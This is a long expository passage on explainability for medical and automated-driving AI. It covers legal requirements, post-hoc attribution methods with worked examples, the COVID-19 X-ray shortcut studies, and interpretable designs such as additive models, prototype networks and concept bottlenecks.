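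This explanation was possible only because the software had separate steps for labelling, prediction and braking, and because Uber recorded them and handed over the data. If a single network had turned camera images directly into steering and braking, there might have been no labels for investigators to read, and they would have had a much harder time finding out why the car didn't brake.

### Who needs an explanation, and when

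A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient usually has time to read a reason. If a pneumonia model gave a low risk "mainly because of asthma", the doctor could see that this was a bad reason to send the patient home and overrule the model. In Tempe, the software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to read and assess an explanation. The NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have seen the woman early enough to avoid the crash or lessen the impact. To do that, the operator would have had to watch the road. An earlier alert would have helped her, but an explanation of the software's reasoning would only have given her something else to look at.

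McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *AI Explainability*, sort the people who want explanations by their relation to the system, and the explanations by whether they come before, during or after an output. They also separate explanations of one output from explanations of the whole model. Applied to these two cases, and with engineers added, their scheme looks roughly like this:

| Who | When | What they need |
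|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Before use and after failures | The patterns the whole model has learned, and the step that failed |
| Regulators | Before approval and during use | Evidence of safety, and the conditions under which it holds |
| Doctors | At the time of the output | The main reasons for this patient's score, and how sure the model is |
| Patients | Before consenting and after a decision | What part the model played, and reasons they can challenge |
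| Safety drivers | Before and during the trip | What the system cannot handle, and an alert that comes in time |
| Accident investigators | After a crash | A record of what the system detected, predicted and did |
| Courts and insurers | After harm | Who made which decisions, and whether they met their obligations |

The asthma rule belongs in the first row because the team found it before any patient depended on the model, and it concerned the whole model rather than one person's score. Medicine therefore needs explanations of the whole model as well as of individual scores. A doctor who saw ten asthmatics a year might never have noticed that the model consistently scored them too low.

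McDermid and colleagues add that technical methods can describe how a model reached an output but cannot justify it. A justification has to refer to what people decided while building the system. For example, developers of a driving system have to decide how many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer pedestrians. In Tempe, a court could not have learned from a full account of the network's arithmetic whether it was reasonable to wait one second before braking, because Uber's engineers had chosen that delay and only they could defend it.

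### What the law requires

Few legal rules on AI in medicine and driving require an explanation of an output. Most instead require information about the system or evidence that it is safe.

| Rule | What it mainly requires | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 15 | Explanation of an output, for certain automated decisions | The person concerned |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Information about the system, including help with interpreting its outputs | The organization and staff using it |
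| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation of a decision and of the system's role in it | The person concerned |
| EU medical device law | Evidence of safety and performance | Assessment bodies and authorities |
| US rules for AI medical devices | Evidence of safety and effectiveness, and information about the system | The regulator and users |
| US exemption for decision-support software | Explanation of an output, as a condition of the exemption | The health professional |
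| UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping | Evidence of safety, and records of events | Approval authorities |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Evidence of safety, and information about the system | Government and its inspectors |
| US federal crash-reporting order | Information about crashes | The road safety regulator |

The "right to explanation" that Ong and Gupta saw in the GDPR was debatable in 2018. The regulation refers to explaining a decision only in recital 71, which is part of its non-binding preamble. Article 15 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but that could have meant only a general description.

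The EU Court of Justice largely settled the question in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract of 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. Telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it has to show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

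"Actually applied" seems to require a faithful explanation, not just a plausible one. The Court's suggestion is also fairly practical, because it doesn't require finding the smallest change that flips a network's output, which is hard. A company can change one entry, run the model again and report the difference. In the pneumonia case, one such explanation would have been "without asthma your risk score would have been higher", which would have revealed the problem.

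However, the right mainly covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. It probably doesn't apply when a doctor actually weighs a risk score against other evidence. It may apply when a hospital simply follows the score, because the Court ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if others rely on it heavily. The right fits driving badly because it concerns decisions about people based on their personal data.

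The AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 13, suppliers must design these systems so that the organizations using them can interpret the outputs, and must provide instructions that state the system's accuracy and known risks. The instructions must also cover the system's ability to explain its outputs, but only "where applicable", so the article does not clearly require such an ability. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, and override or stop it. Article 86 gives people seriously affected by a decision a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in it and of the decision's main elements.

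These duties are not yet in full effect. An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Article 86 covers only listed uses, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

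Under the Act as adopted in 2024, AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment counts as a regulated product. Articles 13 and 14 apply to it, but Article 86 applies only if the software also has a listed use, such as emergency patient triage. A model that helps an emergency department decide whom to admit might count as triage. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to the lighter regime that the Act uses for vehicles. There, Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly, and the Commission only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. This may be sensible for Article 14, because a stop button would have been little use in the last second before the Tempe crash.

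The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not generally require AI medical devices to explain their outputs. It reviews evidence of safety and effectiveness, and its draft guidance of January 2025 recommends telling users about a device's data, performance and limitations. Explanations matter more when developers want to avoid this review. A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software if, among other conditions, health professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so don't have to rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, even if it explains its outputs well. The FDA's 2022 guidance on the exemption, which the agency revised in January 2026, also ruled out software for time-critical decisions, partly because people in a hurry are more likely to accept what a computer suggests.

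Rules for automated driving rely almost entirely on evidence and records. UN Regulation 157, which many countries apply, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. Manufacturers have to document the design, pass tests and show that they manage safety properly. The car must record events such as the system switching on, prompting the driver to take over or starting an emergency manoeuvre. It does not have to record how the software classified nearby objects, which was the key to explaining the Tempe crash. A car could therefore meet the recording rule and still leave investigators without the data they most need. UN negotiators have since drafted a broader regulation for automated driving that would require manufacturers to present a structured argument, with evidence, that their system is safe.

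Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard that automated vehicles be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and provides for inspectors to investigate incidents. The government planned to bring the whole system into operation in 2027. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, and since 2021 companies have had to report certain crashes involving automated driving to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). After the Tempe crash, the NTSB wanted a check before testing as well as reports after crashes. According to a letter from NHTSA (2020), the board recommended that the agency require companies to assess the safety of their own experimental systems if they test them or intend to. The NTSB had found that the agency's existing guidance offered no way to evaluate such systems.

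## The case for explaining a trained network afterwards

The pneumonia team gave up its neural network because nobody could see what it had learned. Many researchers would advise a team in the same position today to keep the network and add post-hoc explanations of its scores.

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued for explaining a model's predictions because ordinary testing can miss its flaws. Developers usually test a model on examples they set aside before training. Those examples come from the same source as the training data, so they share its flaws. In one case from the paper, the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the correct answer. A model that relied on ID numbers would pass the test but fail on new patients. This would be hard to notice from the predictions alone, but a list of the inputs that most influenced them would have the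 ID number near the top.

They also want one tool that works on any model, so that developers can compare very different models and keep using the tool when better models come along. Lundberg and Lee (2017) explain in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that a simple model is its own best explanation, but a complex model needs a separate, simpler model to stand in for it. They add that complex models are often the most accurate for large datasets, though supporters of simple models dispute this.

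Ribeiro and colleagues require a short explanation to match a complex model's behavior only around the case in question, since they don't claim it can be faithful everywhere. The main methods define "around the case" differently, and the difference matters a lot.

### Fitting a simple model around one case

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is Ribeiro and colleagues' own method. It alters one input many times and records what happens to the output. The program first divides the input into parts that a person can recognize, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. It makes many copies with random parts missing (in an image, it paints the patches grey), runs each copy through the model, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It then fits a linear model g to the results by minimizing

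Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here f(z) is the model's output for copy z, D is its distance from the original x, and σ sets how far away a copy can be and still count. To keep the explanation readable, the user limits how many parts can have a weight, for example to ten.

In one example, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and got 94% of the held-out posts right. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the collection, and its test score didn't reveal this because the test posts had the same quirk.

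For the two-finding network, whose output is 1 when exactly one finding is present, LIME's weights depend heavily on σ, which the user chooses. A patient with both findings has a = b = 1 and an output of 0. The four possible copies, including the original, have outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 0. If σ is very small, the copy with neither finding hardly counts, and each finding gets a weight close to −1. If σ is very large, all four copies count equally and both weights are 0. With σ = 1, each weight is −0.46.

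Nothing in the network determines which σ is right, but the quality of the fit gives some warning. At σ = 1, the linear model accounts for only about 35% of the weighted variation in the output. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a highly non-linear model may have no faithful linear explanation, and they suggest showing users an estimate of the fit.

### Dividing the output among the inputs

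Game theorists have a rule for dividing a group's winnings among players whose contributions depend on one another. Bring the players in one at a time, note how much each one adds, and average over every possible order. If the players are a model's inputs, the share of input i is its Shapley value:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs other than i, M is the total number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are known. The first bracket is the fraction of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

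For the patient with both findings, the baseline is a patient with neither. Adding a first raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding b then lowers it to 0. In the other order, b raises the output and a lowers it. Each finding adds 1 in one order and −1 in the other, so both Shapley values are 0.

Most models can't run with an input missing, so the user has to decide what "missing" means. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), defines v(S) as the model's average output over cases that share the known inputs. This compares the patient with an average patient instead of one who has neither finding. If half of all patients have a, half have b, and the two are independent, the average output is 0.5. Learning that the patient has one finding leaves the average at 0.5, and learning that they also have the other lowers it to 0. Averaged over the two orders in which the findings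 can be learned, each gets −0.25. The two scores add up to −0.5, the difference between this patient's output of 0 and the average of 0.5.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, once the user has decided what "missing" means, only Shapley values have three properties together:

- The scores and the base value add up to the model's output.
- An absent input gets a score of zero.
- If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score does not fall.

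LIME with its usual weights can violate the first or the last. Lundberg and Lee also worked out different weights for the altered copies, and with these LIME's regression returns exactly the Shapley values.

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation. The 46 facts about each patient in the pneumonia data can be combined into about 70 trillion sets, so software has to sample them or use shortcuts that suit a particular type of model.

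### Following the slope

For a neural network, computing the gradient is quicker than running thousands of altered copies. The gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Colouring each pixel of an image by its gradient gives the simplest kind of heatmap. For the patient with both findings, the local formula is y = 2 − a − b, so the gradient is −1 for each finding.

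Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a tiny network for which the slope is misleading:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. But it stops rising at x = 1, so the slope at x = 2 is zero and the only input appears not to matter. Their remedy, integrated gradients, is to add up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline x′, such as an all-black image, to the actual input x:

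IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the network and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The scores always add up to the difference between the network's outputs at the input and the baseline. For the patient with both findings and a baseline of (0, 0), the slope for each finding is +1 on the first half of the line from baseline to input and −1 on the second half, so both findings get a score of 0. The method needs between 20 and 300 gradient calculations per output, which is practical even for large images.

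Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree here, but they don't always. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated gradients give the first input all the credit, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the inputs. Shapley values give each input half, because neither can raise the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective".

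Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argued for integrated gradients from axioms because they could not think of an experiment that would separate a misbehaving model from a misbehaving explanation. Their paper and Lundberg and Lee's both include a proof that the favoured method is the only one of its kind with certain desirable properties. The proofs start from different lists of properties, so they can't settle which method to use. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that other researchers have found counterexamples to the 2017 uniqueness claims for integrated gradients, and they give four sets of axioms that do single out the method within a class of methods.

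*Grad-CAM* (2016) describes a heatmap method for convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small sets of weights across it. Inside such a network, each channel k is a coarse grid of numbers Aᵏ that roughly follows the layout of the image. Grad-CAM takes the slope of the output score y with respect to every cell of a channel, averages these slopes to get one weight per channel, and adds up the weighted grids:

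heatmap = ReLU( Σₖ αₖAᵏ ), where αₖ is the average of ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ over all cells i, j

The ReLU discards regions that count against the output, and the software then stretches the grid over the original image. The result is blurry because the grid has far fewer cells than the image has pixels. For the mole with the ruler beside it, Grad-CAM might show that the corner of the photograph containing the ruler mattered, but not which marks on the ruler. Developers can apply Grad-CAM to a finished network without retraining it, but not to the two-finding network, which has no grid.

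### Finding the smallest change

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to an input x that would make a model f give the desired output. It is the x′ closest to x for which f(x′) is that output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) considers such explanations as a way for people to understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. The supplier doesn't have to reveal how the model works, which may be part of the appeal.

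The patient with both findings has two equally small counterfactuals, because removing either a or b alone would have changed the output to 1. For a large network, finding the smallest change with certainty can be intractable, so practical software searches for a small change without guaranteeing that it is the smallest. Images are harder still, because the smallest change that flips the output is often a scatter of invisible pixel adjustments that a radiologist would learn nothing from.

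### Why the answers differ

| Method | Question | Answer for a = b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | What happens to the output if this finding becomes slightly stronger? | −1 each |
| LIME with σ = 1 | What weight does this finding get in the best linear fit to similar cases? | −0.46 each |
| Shapley values, baseline 0,0 | How much does this finding add on average when the findings arrive one at a time? | 0 each |
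| Integrated gradients, baseline 0,0 | How much does this finding add in total as both grow together from nothing? | 0 each |
| SHAP, average patient | How far does knowing about this finding move the output from the average? | −0.25 each |
| Counterfactual | What is the smallest change that would make the output 1? | Remove a, or remove b |

All of these answers are correct, and simple arithmetic can confirm them. The gradient is −1 because a slightly milder symptom would raise the output. The zeros follow because the output is the same for this patient as for one with neither finding, and the two findings play identical roles, so each gets an equal share of a difference of zero.

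Readers can mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another. A doctor who saw scores of 0 and 0 might conclude that the network had ignored both findings, although removing either one would flip the output. If the scores were −1 and −1, the doctor might wrongly apply them to patients with only one finding. Such mistakes are more likely when a heatmap isn't labeled with its method and baseline.

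Supporters can reply that engineers looking for faults don't need exact scores. If a patient's ID number or a ruler gets a large score under any sensible method, the engineers have found something to investigate. The COVID-19 X-ray classifiers are the best example of this use.

### The COVID-19 X-ray classifiers

In 2020 several groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), at the University of Washington, suspected that the networks had learned something other than the disease. Their study, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. Other groups had usually published instructions for making their networks instead of the trained networks, so the researchers built a typical one and varied it. They ended up auditing hundreds, according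 to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Their results strictly apply to close imitations of the reported networks.

They put together two datasets. Dataset I copied the usual recipe, and Dataset II was meant to be fairer because both of its halves came from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues report these AUCs in the preprint:

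| Training data | X-rays from the source without COVID-19 | X-rays from the COVID-19 source | AUC on new X-rays from the same dataset | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 112,120, from one US hospital | 408, from journal figures and websites | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II | 96,270, from one hospital in Valencia | 1,596, from several hospitals in the region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

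Since 0.5 is chance, the first network lost about half of its advantage over guessing on X-rays from elsewhere, and the second lost about 60%. This is probably because each dataset's COVID-19 cases came from one source and its other cases from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicts the diagnosis. Janizek told the Allen School (2021), his university's computer science school, that a system in this situation can learn to recognize datasets without learning anything about the disease.

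*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) tested a network trained on X-rays from two hospital systems. The network reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems, but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third. Ranking patients only by how common pneumonia was in their hospital system, without using the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the test data from the first two systems.

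DeGrave and colleagues first ruled out some other explanations. Simpler models, including a logistic regression on features from an image network, did no better on the other dataset. Counting an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 didn't close the gap either. They then used three methods to find out what the networks relied on.

The first was a set of heatmaps from a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, here X-rays from patients without COVID-19. Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs, as they should. Many also highlighted the letters marking the left or right side of the body, or arrows drawn on a published figure. Others highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart or the shoulders. Radiologists don't routinely look for COVID-19 in any of these places, but the style of the letters and the position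 of the patient differed between the sources.

The second method produced counterfactual images. The researchers trained generative networks to turn an X-ray without COVID-19 into one that looked as if it came from the COVID-19 group, and vice versa. This avoids the problem of invisible pixel changes, because the altered image has to look like a real X-ray. The networks changed lung density, which is medically sensible, but also often added or removed letters and altered the borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the opposite class.

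The third was to edit X-rays by hand. When the researchers took the letter from an X-ray with COVID-19 and put it on one without, the network's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of another image raised the probability from about 1 in 76,000 to about 1 in 120. These are single images, but the researchers compared each edit with up to 1,000 random patches of the same size, and these had much smaller effects.

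The case is strong, but explanation was only part of how the problem was found. Testing on the other dataset had already shown that something was wrong. The heatmaps suggested what it was, and the edits confirmed it. A person still had to recognize that a letter in the corner of an X-ray is medically irrelevant. Someone who saw only the heatmaps that highlighted the lungs might have approved the network.

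The best argument for explaining a network as well as testing it is that some shortcuts also work at other hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and these networks kept an AUC of about 0.95 or higher on the other dataset. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a COVID-19 classifier can score better at both by recognizing men, and a test at the second hospital will not reveal the shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the rest came from shortcuts that work at both hospitals.

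Some shortcuts are hard to show on a heatmap. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, show that differences in contrast and sharpness between X-ray machines can mislead a COVID-19 classifier. Sharpness is a property of the whole picture, so there is no region to highlight. Ribeiro and colleagues described this limit in 2016, pointing out that no set of image patches could explain a model that calls every sepia-toned photograph "retro". Zhang, Griner and colleagues instead trained separate models to check a dataset for contrast and sharpness shortcuts.

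Finding a general fault before a model goes into use is also different from noticing a single wrong output afterwards. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) examines whether heatmaps can reveal such errors at an unfamiliar hospital.

Engineers could use the same method, forming a suspicion from heatmaps and testing it by editing the images, on a network that turns camera images directly into steering angles. If the network steered well on every test route but heatmaps from recorded drives kept highlighting the guard rail instead of the lane markings, the engineers could erase the rail from the recorded images and run them through the network again. If the steering angle changed sharply, they would know to collect more training data from roads without guard rails before anyone drove the car on such a road.

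## The case for building models that can be understood

Developers could build a model that needs no separate explanation, instead of explaining a black box afterwards. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that they should always try this first when a model will affect someone's health or freedom. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2019.

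### Rudin's argument

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. If it imitated the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. So if people still need both, the two must differ on some cases, and the explanation is wrong in those cases. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a doctor can't tell whether a particular patient is in that 10%.

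Even an explanation that always matched a model's output could be wrong about how the model produced it. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had a weight in the linear model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, and COMPAS seems to be non-linear, so a linear model fitted to its scores could give race a weight even if COMPAS never used race.

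This argument works well against a simple model that stands in for a black box across many cases, but less well against a true statement about one output, such as the exact local formula of a ReLU network or "there is a ruler in the picture". Rudin objects that partial explanations often omit what matters. She shows two nearly identical heatmaps of one photograph, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They show which part of the picture mattered, but not why it counted as a dog.

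She also objects on practical grounds that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to allow for it themselves, and some may not know they need to. A readable score sheet would make the omission obvious. COMPAS also needs more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

Rudin concedes that readable models take more work. One way to build them is to have a program search for the model that minimizes

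share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to remove at least one percentage point of error to be worth including. Finding the best rule list is intractable in the worst case, but a program called CORELS found it for a set of Florida court data in under a minute. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that it is about as accurate as COMPAS.

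Rudin suggests two possible policies. Under the stricter one, nobody could use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model existed. Under the weaker one, anyone introducing a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The weaker policy seems easier to defend, because it would produce the evidence needed to apply the stricter one. Rudin warns that the stricter policy could drive companies away from useful work if regulators applied it too broadly.

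### Additive models

A score sheet gives each finding a fixed number of points. An additive model replaces the points with a curve for each input, so that risk can rise slowly with age until 65 and steeply afterwards. The version that Caruana and colleagues used on the pneumonia data also has terms for pairs of inputs. Its name is GA2M, for "generalized additive model plus interactions", and a popular type is the explainable boosting machine. The formula is

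s = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a starting value, each fᵢ is the curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is a table or coloured map for a pair of inputs. The sum s is the log-odds of death, the logarithm of the probability of dying divided by the probability of surviving. The formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) converts s to the probability of death. To learn the curves, the training program cycles through the inputs many times, adjusting one curve slightly at each step to reduce the remaining error. It then adds the pairs that reduce the error most. With 46 inputs there are 1,035 possible pairs, too many for a doctor to review, so the developers keep only a few.

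For an invented pneumonia patient whose pair terms are all zero, the whole computation might be:

| Term | Contribution to the log-odds |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.2 |
| Age | +0.8 |
| Urea in the blood | +0.5 |
| Asthma | −0.3 |
| Total | −1.2, a risk of 23% |

The table is both the explanation and the calculation, so it can't be unfaithful. As with the asthma weight in the logistic regression, the developers can set the asthma term to 0, which changes the total to −0.9 and the risk to 29%. If they instead deleted asthma from the data before training, the model could learn the same pattern from something correlated with asthma, such as an inhaler prescription. Editing the finished curve avoids this. Still, the 29% reflects a human judgement rather than an estimate from data.

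A GA2M can reproduce the two-finding network exactly, as a + b − 2ab, where −2ab is a pair term. But it cannot reproduce a network that outputs 1 when an odd number of three findings is present. If each finding is present in half of all patients, independently of the others, no single finding or pair helps predict the output, and the model can do no better than predict 50% for everyone. Medical data rarely follow such a pattern. A bigger limitation is that additive models need inputs that are meaningful on their own, such as age, unlike the brightness of one pixel in an X-ray.

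### Prototype networks

For images, Rudin and her colleagues start from how experts explain a judgement to each other. A birdwatcher, for example, might point to a bird's throat and say it looks like a clay-coloured sparrow's. A prototype network similarly classifies a picture by comparing its parts with parts of training pictures. The original design, ProtoPNet, dates from 2019.

ProtoPNet first runs the picture through an ordinary image network, which turns it into a coarse grid with a list of numbers in each cell. Each prototype is a list of the same length. As *Beyond L₂* (2026) sets out, the program measures the distance d between every cell and every prototype and converts it into a similarity score:

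similarity = log( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) )

If the constant ε is 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7, and a squared distance of 10 scores 0.1. The program keeps the best score for each prototype, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results for each class. During training, it replaces every prototype with the nearest patch from a training picture, so people can see what the prototype is. The explanation consists of those patches, their scores and their weights.

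Barnett, Schwartz, Rudin and colleagues (2021) adapted this design to breast X-rays in *IAIA-BL*. Doctors recommend a biopsy for any mass with more than a 2% chance of being cancer, so if a model gives only a probability, 5% and 95% lead to the same decision. Barnett and colleagues therefore wanted a system that also describes the edge of the mass, as a radiologist would. The edge can be circumscribed (sharp), indistinct (blurred) or spiculated (spiky), and a spiky edge is a typical sign of cancer.

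IAIA-BL has 11 prototypes and a grid of 196 cells. For each prototype it averages the nine best matches instead of keeping only the best one. It combines these averages into a score for each type of edge, and then computes

s = −16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated

The probability of cancer is 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − 155)/100)), where s is the score. A radiologist who disagrees that the edge is spiky can see which part of the picture produced the score and discount that score.

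Their first attempt shows that a prototype network can also learn shortcuts. An ordinary ProtoPNet was accurate on the breast X-rays, but it relied on regions with no medical relevance. To fix this, the researchers had a radiologist mark the relevant parts of 30 images and penalized matches anywhere else during training. In the final system, 94% of the most strongly matching pixels lay within the lesion, compared with 51% for ProtoPNet. But only 41% lay on the parts of the edge that the radiologist considered relevant, up from 24%. The evidence is also limited, because the test set had 78 images and the researchers had excluded masses with obscured or finely lobed edges, which were more than half of their collection.

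A more basic problem is that a patch can get a high similarity score even when a person sees no resemblance to the prototype. The score is computed by comparing lists of numbers from an ordinary deep network, and nobody can read how the network produced them. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the problem by adding imperceptible noise to photographs of birds. The networks still named the right species, but one now matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than the real head had received.

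In their other experiment, they saved the training pictures of half the species as heavily compressed JPEG files. The networks then gave high similarity scores to compressed test pictures of those species and much lower scores to the uncompressed originals, although people could hardly tell the two versions apart. The networks had come to rely partly on the compression, and nothing in the explanation revealed it. This result is more worrying for a hospital because medical collections often mix images from different sources, as the COVID-19 ones did, while anyone adding malicious noise to an X-ray is unlikely.

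In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate how similar the matched patches looked, and found that the ratings differed from the scores of two prototype models. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that people's fine-grained ratings of vague qualities are unreliable, and that the study hid the models' scores from the raters. These are reasonable criticisms of the measurement, but they don't explain Hoffmann and colleagues' results, which didn't rely on ratings.

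*This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) collects the many repairs that designers have proposed in 53 papers. They include showing several patches for each prototype so that people can guess what the patches have in common, separating colour from shape and texture, and letting users delete bad prototypes. In a study of skin lesions, one network had a prototype for coloured patches that appeared only in the photographs of benign lesions, much like the ruler beside the mole. Anyone who looked through the prototypes could spot it, which is an advantage over a black box, where somebody would have to think of testing for coloured patches.

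None of this guarantees that people will understand a match. Elhadri and colleagues suggest changing the colour of a patch and checking whether the prototype still matches. That would be a faithful test, but it is also the kind of post-hoc experiment that prototype networks were supposed to make unnecessary. They conclude that these networks "are not intrinsically interpretable in practice", and they found no paper in their collection that addressed safety and practical use. Hoffmann and colleagues report that training on noisy or altered images makes the matches more stable but somewhat reduces accuracy. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) reports matches that are 17% closer than those of the best earlier design, but it used automated measures of visual similarity because testing with people was not feasible.

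### Concept bottlenecks

A prototype has no name, so the user has to work out what it stands for. A concept bottleneck avoids this by using concepts that people chose in advance. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues described the general design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One network, g, turns the input x into scores for named concepts, and a second model, f, computes the output from those scores alone:

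output = f(g(x))

Suppose a mole model has three concepts and the second step is

log-odds of melanoma = −3 + 2 × irregular border + 2 × uneven colour + 1.5 × large diameter

For one photograph the concept scores are 1, 1 and 0, so the log-odds are 1 and the risk is 73%. The dermatologist sees that the "uneven colour" is only glare from the flash and changes that score to 0. The log-odds fall to −1 and the risk to 27%. No heatmap allows this kind of correction. When Koh and colleagues replaced a model's predicted concepts for knee X-rays with radiologists' values, its error fell. But those values were correct, and a tired doctor who entered wrong ones could make the output worse.

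The known failure is leakage, meaning that a concept score carries information besides the concept. This can happen because the scores are usually not exactly 0 or 1. Suppose developers train both steps together, and the model scores "irregular border" at 0.90 when there is no ruler in the photograph and 0.99 when there is one. If the second step computes the log-odds as 40 × border − 37, the risk is 27% without the ruler and 93% with it. In both cases the screen shows "irregular border: yes". Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. A doctor who confirmed the irregular border in the photograph without a ruler, by changing 0.90 to 1, would raise the risk from 27% to 95%.

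One remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before the second step, which stops most of the leakage. Another is to train the second step on concept values that people supplied, so that it never learns to use the decimals. Both can make diagnoses less accurate if the listed concepts omit something relevant, since the leaked information may have been helping. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that the obvious remedies do not fully work.

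Even without leakage, a score may not measure what its name suggests. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which the learned concepts did not correspond to the real ones. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) checks whether the image region that best matches a concept lies inside the box that marks the right part of the object. This would catch a "red beak" score that came from the background, but not one that came from the beak's shape.

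The best-known medical system with a readable middle step analyses eye scans. De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, from DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, described it in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (2018). The first network turns a three-dimensional scan of the retina into a map that labels each point as a type of tissue, fluid or other feature. The second network receives only the map and recommends how urgently the patient needs a specialist. It learned from 14,884 scans, and its recommendations were about as good as experts'.

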